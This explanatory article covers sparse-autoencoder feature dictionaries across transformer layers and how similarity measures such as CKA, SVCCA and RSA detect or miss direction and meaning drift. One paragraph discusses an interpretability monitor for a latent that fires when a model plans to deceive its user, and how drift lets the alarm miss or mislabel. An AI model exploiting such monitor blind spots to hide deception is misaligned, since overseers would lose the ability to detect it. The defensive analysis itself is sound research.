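# Can one feature dictionary describe many layers of a neural network? The evidence from representational similarity

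## What is a feature dictionary, and what would it mean for one to cover many layers?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions, learned from data, that researchers use to describe a neural network's internal activity. A layer's activity is a long vector of numbers that mean little individually. With the dictionary, researchers can rewrite this vector as a sum of a few entries. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as French text or the inside of a quotation. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its output, and is mostly applied to large language models.

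These models process text in a stack of layers, often several dozen, and researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each one. This produces dozens of lists with no given way to match their entries. A single dictionary for all the layers would be tidier, but it would assume that an entry means the same thing at every layer where it appears. "The same thing" can be understood in at least three ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same entry.

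### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

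Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream in layer $k$ after attention and before the MLP. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the vector after layer 10 plus everything layers 11 through 20 added.

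Suppose that layer 3 adds a vector $v$ whenever the text is French. Unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, $v$ is still in the sum at layer 20, pointing the same way, and every layer in between can detect it with the same dot product. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. This persistence is a good basic argument for a shared vocabulary across layers.

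It falls short of a proof, because layers can also delete information. Many neurons share the stream's limited space. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 MLP neurons per stream dimension before the midpoint of a 50-layer model. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read. The architecture also allows a layer to cancel $v$ and write the same information along a different direction, as long as later layers read it from there.

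### Why the dictionary has more entries than the stream has dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that its strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. This assumption is often useful, but Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

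If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a stream of 1,000 dimensions could hold only 1,000 features. In superposition, a network represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones by letting their directions overlap.

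Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Five directions spaced evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias followed by a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) can filter out such small readings, and the overlap causes little error if neighbours are rarely active together. That large language models do this on a large scale remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise in other ways, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

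### How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

The standard tool for building a feature dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors using only a few of its many units at a time. These units, called latents, are part of the SAE, and a given latent may or may not capture a real feature of the model.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each latent, its activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,

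$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where $z$ holds the latent activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $b$ is a learned offset, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$. TopK is the sparsity rule: it keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Older SAEs use a ReLU in place of TopK and add a penalty $\lambda \sum_j z_j$ to the error, which pushes activations towards zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, spell out the trade-off: a large $\lambda$ gives few active latents and a worse reconstruction, and without any penalty the SAE can copy its input without separating anything.

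A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a stream of three dimensions and an SAE of four latents with decoder directions $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0,1,0)$, $d_3=(0,0,1)$ and $d_4=(0.6,0.8,0)$. Let the encoder use the same four vectors, set the offset to zero, and keep $k=2$. For the activation $x=(1.3,\,1.5,\,2.0)$ the four dot products are 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.98. TopK keeps 2.0 and 1.98, and the decoder returns

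$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,d_3 + 1.98\,d_4 \approx (1.19,\ 1.58,\ 2.00)$$

with a squared error of about 0.02. Without $d_4$, the best two latents would be $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the error would be 1.69. The extra, non-orthogonal direction pays for itself on any input that lies near it.

### Three yardsticks for a dictionary

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

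$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

An FVU of 0 is perfect, and a dictionary that always returned the average activation would score about 1. If the variance in the small case were 8, the four-latent SAE would have an FVU of 0.0025 on that input, compared with 0.21 without $d_4$. Dividing by the variance matters when one SAE covers several layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that activation vectors grow longer with depth, so an SAE that minimised plain squared error would favour the layers with the longest vectors.

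FVU is hard to interpret without the number of active latents, often written $L_0$, because any dictionary reconstructs better if it can use more latents at once. TopK fixes this number in advance, and Barez and colleagues report common choices between 32 and 150.

The remaining measure is the increase in the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace activations. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at some layer, and runs the later layers on the result. This detects reconstruction errors that are small as vectors but have a large effect on the model's predictions. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so an increase of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of this probability has fallen to about 61% of what it was.

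The same rise in loss can look small or large depending on how it is reported. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. It scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means wiping out the activations and 100% means leaving them unchanged. But when GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The percentage is high because wiping out the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

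All three metrics measure how faithfully a dictionary reconstructs activations. A dictionary could score well on them at layers 5 and 20 even if one of its latents represented French at layer 5 and legal boilerplate at layer 20. Good reconstruction at both layers shows that the dictionary's directions are useful at both, but not that they mean the same thing.

### Three ways to be the same feature

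We can compare two latents at different layers by direction, activation pattern, or effect. Comparing direction means checking whether their decoder vectors point the same way, with a cosine near 1. This takes the least compute, since the vectors are in the SAE's weights and the test doesn't require running the model on any text. Comparing activation patterns means checking whether the latents fire on the same tokens, with strengths that rise and fall together, which takes a lot of data. Comparing effects means removing each latent's contribution from the stream and checking whether the model's scores for possible next tokens change in the same way, which requires intervening on the model as it runs.

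To illustrate the differences, suppose a model has a feature that tracks French text, and a researcher has trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of layers 4 to 7.

| After layer | Decoder direction | Fires on | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $v$ | all French text | French next words become less likely |
| 5 | $w$, with cosine 0.2 to $v$ | all French text | French next words become less likely |
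| 6 | $w$ | French quotations in English text | French next words become less likely |
| 7 | $w$ | French quotations in English text | almost nothing |

Between layers 4 and 5, the model cancels $v$ and writes the same information along $w$. This makes it a new feature if we judge by direction, but the same feature by the other two tests. Layer 6 then uses the signal and erases it everywhere except inside quotations, so the direction stays the same but the inputs that activate the feature change. Layer 7 reads the remaining signal and adds a push towards French words to the residual stream. After layer 7, the vector is still present and the latent still fires on the same tokens, but no layer uses $w$, so it has no further effect.

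The change from $v$ to $w$ is direction drift, a change from layer to layer in the direction that carries a feature. The changes at layers 6 and 7 are meaning drift, a change in the inputs a latent responds to or in its effect on the output. Meaning drift can also come from further training of the model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call direction drift "feature drift" in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and Lawson and colleagues use "representation drift" for changes in the stream as a whole.

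In real models, the three are not always separate. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports that latents in successive layers have better-aligned directions when their interpretations are more alike, but warns that the stream's organisation may shift over many layers. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), researchers took the decoder direction of one latent at layer 28 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and added it to the stream at earlier layers. This changed the model's behaviour about as strongly as adding it at layer 28, so for that latent the same direction had a similar effect across those layers.

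This is not guaranteed, however. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that even at a single location, two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have orthogonal directions. Direction is also a poor guide to which latents activate which others. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano et al., 2026) examines how latents in the stream after layer 7 of a small model, Pythia-160M, combine with latents in layer 8's MLP output to activate latents after layer 8. Deleting the MLP latent's contribution confirmed 38,125 strong cases. In 88% of them, neither contributing latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the latent it helped activate. A partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B gave 54%. A latent can help activate a different feature, so these figures do not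 measure how often direction fails to identify the same feature, but they do show that comparing directions misses many of the interactions between latents.

Effect is the hardest of the three to determine, because a latent may not have a single effect. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and examined the resulting changes in the output. Few latents shifted the output in a consistent direction. Anyone claiming that a latent keeps its effect from layer 5 to layer 6 therefore has to specify the inputs for which this holds.

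### Three designs, and what hangs on the choice

A shared-direction dictionary gives each latent the same decoder direction at every layer. Lawson and colleagues built one by training a single SAE on activations from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation per input but a separate decoder direction for each layer. The remaining option is to train a separate dictionary for each layer and then match latents across them, either by how strongly their activations correlate or, as in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions.

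Each design has a built-in criterion for treating features at different layers as the same. A shared-direction dictionary would need two latents for the French feature at layers 4 and 5, but only one for layers 5, 6 and 7. A crosscoder can use one latent for layers 4 and 5, since the same tokens activate the feature at both, but not for layers 5 and 6, because no single activation fits both. Neither design requires a latent to have the same effect at each layer.

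One reason to share a dictionary across layers is to reduce the resources needed to interpret a model. These can be large: Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a suite of interpretability tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models. Sharing is more likely to save human and automated labour than computation, because there are fewer latents to label and check. Lawson and colleagues estimate that one SAE for all layers takes about as much computation as a separate SAE for each, given the same amount of text. Designs in which every layer's latents write to many other layers can take more. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless engineers exploit the sparsity.

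A shared dictionary can also simplify accounts of what the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and combine partway through to form a third, which also persists. A separate dictionary for each layer would give 13 latents in total, connected mostly by arrows that show a feature causing itself one layer later, while an ideal crosscoder would give three. They acknowledge that the shorter account probably differs from the causal steps the model takes.

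A wrong match between layers matters more when a latent is used for monitoring. Suppose a safety team finds a latent that fires when a model plans to deceive its user, labels it from examples at one layer, and sets an alarm on it at every layer. Under direction drift, the alarm fails to fire at layers where the plan is still present along another direction. Meaning drift is worse in one respect, because the latent keeps firing under a label that no longer fits. Even an SAE trained on a single layer misses cases. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short" because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. A team that sees a latent stop firing at a later layer therefore has to work out whether the feature has disappeared, changed direction, or is now represented by another latent.

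## What do CKA, SVCCA and RSA measure, and what do they ignore?

Researchers compared the layers of neural networks for years before they trained sparse autoencoders on them. Their usual tool is a representational similarity measure, which takes two sets of activations on the same inputs and returns a single score. A score close to 1 does not show that one dictionary could serve both layers, because every such measure ignores some differences between layers. Several of the popular ones ignore changes of direction, which matter here because a dictionary consists of directions.

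All the measures start from the same data. A researcher runs $n$ inputs through the network (for a language model, usually $n$ tokens in context) and records the activation vectors at two layers. The vectors from one layer form the rows of an $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$, and those from the other form the rows of an $n \times p_2$ matrix $Y$. Row $i$ of each matrix comes from the same input. Most of the measures then centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from its entries.

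### RSA compares distances between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain scans with computer models, and the small volumes of tissue in a scan have no given counterparts among a model's units. Their solution was to compare relations between inputs instead of the activity patterns themselves:

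1. For every pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, compute the distance between their vectors in the first layer, $D_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\|$. The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix.
2. Do the same in the second layer to get $E_{ij} = \|y_i - y_j\|$.
3. List the $n(n-1)/2$ distances from each table in the same order, and correlate the two lists.

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(\{D_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{E_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

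If French and Italian sentences are close to each other and far from computer code in both layers, the RSA score is high. RSA doesn't require matching the units of one layer to those of the other, which *Representational geometry* presents as the method's great convenience. For the same reason, the score doesn't show which direction in each layer represents which feature.

RSA is a family of measures, because the user chooses both the distance and the correlation. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list Euclidean distance and correlation distance (1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns) among the popular options. To compare the resulting sets of distances, they recommend rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, because brain scans may reflect neural activity in a nonlinear way. That reason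 matters little for an artificial network, whose activations can be read exactly. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) instead applies the ordinary Pearson correlation to tables of similarities.

### CCA and SVCCA look for directions that correlate

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a direction in each layer such that the readings along the two directions rise and fall together across the inputs as closely as possible. It then looks for the next-best pair, whose readings must be uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

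$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i)$$

subject to $Xw_i$ being orthogonal to every earlier $Xw_j$, and $Yv_i$ to every earlier $Yv_j$. The usual summary is the average $\bar\rho$, although some researchers average the squares.

CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. One way to compute it is to replace $X$ with $Q_X$, a matrix whose columns span the same space but are orthogonal and have length 1, and do the same for $Y$. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. This replacement gives every direction the same variance, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance.

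This is a problem if the faint directions are mostly noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore added a step before CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) works as follows:

1. Find each layer's principal components: the direction along which its activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.
2. Keep the largest components, enough to explain 99% of the variance, and drop the rest.
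3. Run CCA on what remains and average the correlations.

Raghu and colleagues explain the need for truncation with a hypothetical example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly, but the other 150 carry further useful information. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. If the noise is faint, truncation reduces B to about 50 directions and leaves C with 200, so the two can be distinguished.

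Raghu and colleagues also applied SVCCA to an image classifier. Keeping only the top 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole layer. At least some of these directions were spread over several neurons, so the researchers considered it an advantage that SVCCA doesn't favor any particular set of axes.

### Linear CKA gives more weight to the strong directions

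Centred kernel alignment (CKA), like RSA, starts from a table of relations between inputs. In linear CKA, the most common form, these relations are dot products, so the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $XX^\top$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. After centring, CKA treats each of the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ as a long vector. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between these vectors.

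Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks and gave a formula that is cheaper to compute when there are many inputs:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\ \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products of every column of $X$ with every column of $Y$. It equals the dot product of the two long vectors, so comparing inputs with inputs gives the same result as comparing units with units. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

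CKA turns out to be a close relative of CCA. Write $u_X^i$ for the pattern of readings that the inputs produce along the $i$-th principal component of $X$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_X^i$ for the amount of variation along it (the sum of the squared readings). Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

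Without the $\lambda$ terms, the numerator is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. CKA weights each match between two components by the product of their variances, so a match counts a hundred times as much if both components have ten times the usual variance. SVCCA uses a threshold to drop low-variance directions, whereas CKA gives directions less weight as their variance falls.

Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel in which similarity decreases with distance (the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel) and got similar results in most of their experiments.

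### Two contrasts: cosine and Procrustes

Token-wise cosine similarity is much simpler. It compares each token's vector at one layer with the same token's vector at the other, coordinate by coordinate, and averages:

$$\text{cos}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Comparing two layers coordinate by coordinate only makes sense if coordinate 5, for example, means the same thing in both layers, or if the goal is to find out whether it does. We have no reason to expect the coordinates to match when the layers come from two separately trained networks.

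Orthogonal Procrustes alignment allows for one kind of mismatch. It looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$, and measures the distance that remains. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give the squared distance as

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|Y - XQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

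where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. To get a similarity score, *Geometric Stability* (2026) first scales both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1, then subtracts half the squared distance from 1. This simplifies to $\|X^\top Y\|_* / (\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$. CKA's numerator adds the squares of the same singular values, which favours the large ones more.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, includes an "aligned cosine similarity", which applies the best rotation and then takes the cosine for each token.

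### Which differences should a measure ignore?

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either layer never changes the score. In the table, a rotation may include a reflection, and an invertible linear map is any combination of rotations, stretches and shears that can be undone.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Adding a constant vector | Any invertible linear map |
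|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-wise cosine | no | yes | no | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | no | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes, centred and normalised | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if truncation keeps the same subspace |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No measure in the table is right for every purpose. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent, and that which changes those are depends on the context. Almost everyone wants a measure to ignore the order of the neurons, since it is arbitrary. Reordering is a special case of rotation in the broad sense used here, so any measure with a "yes" in the first column ignores it.

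The argument for CCA's much broader invariance is that the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear change to its input. Suppose that layer computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, where $W$ holds its weights. Replacing $X$ with $XA$ for an invertible $A$, and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, leaves $XW$ and all later computation unchanged. Raghu and colleagues concluded that such a change to $X$ should not affect a similarity score.

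Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections to invariance under invertible linear transformations. The first is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, an index with this invariance can't be used to distinguish between representations. Take any two matrices $X$ and $Y$ of the same width whose $n$ rows are linearly independent. Add rows to each until you have square, invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The invertible map $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ then transforms $X$ exactly into $Y$, so the index must give both the same score when they are compared with any other representation. For example, on 3,000 tokens, all the canonical correlations between two layers of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would be 1, even if one layer held random numbers. This problem is easy to avoid with a language model, because it is easy to run the model on more tokens.

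Their other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that an index invariant to every invertible map discards the relative size of directions, which carries information. Networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns along the large components first. Yet CCA gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest. Invariance to rotation doesn't have this drawback, because rotation preserves every distance and dot product between inputs. Kornblith and colleagues therefore settled on invariance to rotation and uniform scaling only.

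That reasoning suits a comparison between separately trained networks, but not one between two layers of the same residual stream. Vectors at those layers share a coordinate system because every layer adds to the same running sum. A change in a feature's direction between them is therefore a real change in the network's representation, which a rotation-invariant score does not measure.

Klabunde and colleagues also point out that rotated versions of word vectors shouldn't be treated as equivalent when the axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", because rotation changes what each axis represents. Much the same applies to a residual stream described by a labelled feature dictionary, since each label belongs to a particular direction.

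### A test: can the measure find the matching layer?

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed testing a similarity index on several networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. If the index is good, each layer of one network should score as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another.

They ran the check on ten small image classifiers with ten layers each, leaving out the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated it on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The transformer column below uses activations taken just after each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream.

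| Index | Image classifiers, % correct | Transformer encoders, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel (width 0.4) | 99.1 | 98.1 |

The results on image classifiers strongly favoured CKA. Normalisation was essential, since the same quantity without the denominator found the right layer only 22.2% of the time. On the transformers, though, every index did far better than chance, and linear CKA came last of the six in the table. At another point in the sublayer, just after a step that rescales each channel, linear CKA scored 95.6% and both versions of CCA scored less than 88%. So the results don't support a general ranking of the indices, and for residual streams they give no reason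 to prefer linear CKA over CCA.

The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. Ding and colleagues sought a more reliable test by asking whether a measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a transformer language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. They called a deletion detectable once it changed the measure's score more than changing the random starting weights did.

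CKA did not pass the threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, passed it at about 55%, with accuracy still at 75%, but PWCCA was too sensitive to a network's starting weights. It put layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of a BERT with different starting weights than from any other layer of its own network. The CKA result is more worrying for dictionaries, because a feature that fires on very few tokens usually adds little to the variance, and CKA can stay high when such a feature disappears.

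None of these measures takes into account how later layers use the activations, so none tests whether two features are the same by the effect criterion. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested effect directly by "stitching" networks, in which they passed one network's activations through a learned linear map and fed them into the upper half of another. CKA did not reliably predict how well the combined network performed, and combinations that performed well could differ in CKA.

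In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks. They found that SVCCA sometimes gave a higher similarity score to a trained and an untrained network of the same architecture than to two trained networks of different architectures, even though only the trained networks could do the task.

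### Four inputs, two changes

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents four inputs: a French text at $(1,0)$, a German text at $(-1,0)$, a piece of Python code at $(0,1)$ and a legal contract at $(0,-1)$. These points average to zero, so they need no centring.

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\quad
Y_{\text{rot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1\\ -1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad
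Y_{\text{str}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & 3\\ 0 & -3\end{pmatrix}$$

$Y_{\text{rot}}$ is a later layer in which everything has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, and $Y_{\text{str}}$ is one in which the second axis is three times as long.

| Measure | After the rotation | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Token-wise cosine | 0 | 1 |
| CCA and SVCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.89 |
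| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman correlation | 1 | 0 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.32 |
| RSA, correlation distance | −0.5 | 1 |

The rotation turns each input's vector to a right angle with its old one, so the cosine between them is always 0. It preserves all six distances between inputs and all the dot products, so CKA and RSA with Euclidean distance both score 1. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation and undoes it. The first column of $X$ is identical to the second column of $Y_{\text{rot}}$, and the second column of $X$ is the first column of $Y_{\text{rot}}$ with its sign reversed, so both canonical correlations in CCA are 1.

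After the stretch, each vector points the same way as before, so every cosine is 1. CCA rescales each column to length 1 before comparing, which removes the stretch completely. SVCCA does the same, since the shorter axis still holds 10% of the variance and survives truncation. For CKA the three matrices are

$$Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&18\end{pmatrix}$$

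and the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2^2+6^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+18^2}} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{328}} \approx 0.78$$

A stronger stretch would lower the score a little more, but never below 0.71, even if the gap between French and German became negligible compared with the gap between Python and contracts. The Procrustes similarity is $(2+6)/(2\sqrt{20}) \approx 0.89$.

RSA with Spearman correlation gives the oddest result. Before the stretch, French and German are 2 apart, as are Python and the contract, and the other four pairs are all about 1.41 apart. Afterwards French and German are still 2 apart, Python and the contract are 6 apart, and the other four pairs are about 3.16 apart. Spearman correlation replaces the distances with their ranks and gives tied distances their average rank:

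| Pair | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| French–German | 5.5 | 1 |
| Python–contract | 5.5 | 6 |
| Each of the other four | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The average rank is 3.5. The French–German pair contributes $2 \times (-2.5)$ to the covariance, the Python–contract pair contributes $2 \times 2.5$, and the other pairs contribute nothing, so the total is 0.

This many ties is unusual, and the drop would rarely be this extreme with real activations. Nili and colleagues recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau_A$, when some of the compared models predict ties. In this example, it also gives 0 for the stretch. The rotation leaves every distance unchanged, but $\tau_A$ is only 0.53 because it doesn't count tied pairs as agreeing.

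The last row of the table reverses the pattern. Correlation distance subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates from that vector, and this average depends on where the axes are, so a rotation changes the distances. The effect is largest in two dimensions, where the correlation between two vectors is always 1 or −1. If RSA's tables are instead filled with dot products and compared by Pearson correlation over all the entries, RSA becomes identical to linear CKA and gives 0.78. Unless a paper names the distance and the correlation it uses, "RSA" could therefore refer to any of four very different numbers for the same stretch.

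### What this means for a dictionary

A dictionary for this first layer could have four latents, with decoder directions $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and only one latent active at a time. It would reconstruct every input exactly at that layer, and a researcher could label the latents "French", "German", "Python" and "contract".

After the rotation, the same four directions still rebuild every point exactly. The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 at both layers, and CKA is 1. But every label is now wrong: the French text is at $(0,1)$ and activates the latent labelled "Python", the German text activates "contract", the Python code activates "German", and the contract activates "French". The rotation is direction drift for the French feature and meaning drift for a latent whose direction is fixed.

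After the stretch, each latent still fires on the same input, and the only change is that "Python" and "contract" have an activation of 3 instead of 1. The labels are still correct and the reconstruction is still exact, yet CKA has fallen to 0.78 and one common version of RSA to 0. Someone who used CKA to decide which of the two later layers could share the first layer's dictionary would choose the wrong one.

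Token-wise cosine gives the right answer in both cases, and the reason applies more generally. It equals 1 when a token's vector at the later layer is a positive multiple of its vector at the earlier one. All of the encoder's dot products for that token then scale by the same factor, so a TopK autoencoder with zero offset selects the same latents at both layers.

The guarantee holds only when the cosine is exactly 1, though, and a high average can be misleading. If we add a third coordinate to the example and set it to 10 for every input at both layers, the rotation moves French from $(1,0,10)$ to $(0,1,10)$. The large constant makes the cosine between these vectors $100/101$, or about 0.99, although all four labels are just as wrong as before. Subtracting each layer's average vector first removes the constant, and the cosine returns to 0.

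## How alike are the layers of one network?

Neighbouring layers of a trained network nearly always get high similarity scores, and in many networks long runs of layers are almost indistinguishable by CKA. Single concepts look much less stable across layers. In a study of 29 language models, the direction that separates text expressing a concept from text without it rotated by an average of about 73 degrees over the layers where the concept takes shape. Both findings can hold for the same model because rotating a layer's representation doesn't change its CKA scores.

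### Blocks of similar layers

Kornblith and colleagues trained image classifiers of several depths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the layers within each network. In the network eight times as deep as the basic version, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations gave results consistent with this, and the researchers took the pattern as a sign that something was wrong with the network.

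In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found runs of layers with similar representations in both very deep and very wide image classifiers. On a grid with one row and one column per layer, the high CKA scores form large bright squares, which they call block structure. In networks with visible blocks, the first principal component of the activations explains a large fraction of the variance and stays much the same throughout a block. Removing this component almost eliminated the blocks, so a block may reflect one strong component more than everything else the layers represent. Each layer inside a block still applies a nonlinear transformation to its input, even when the CKA scores are near 1.

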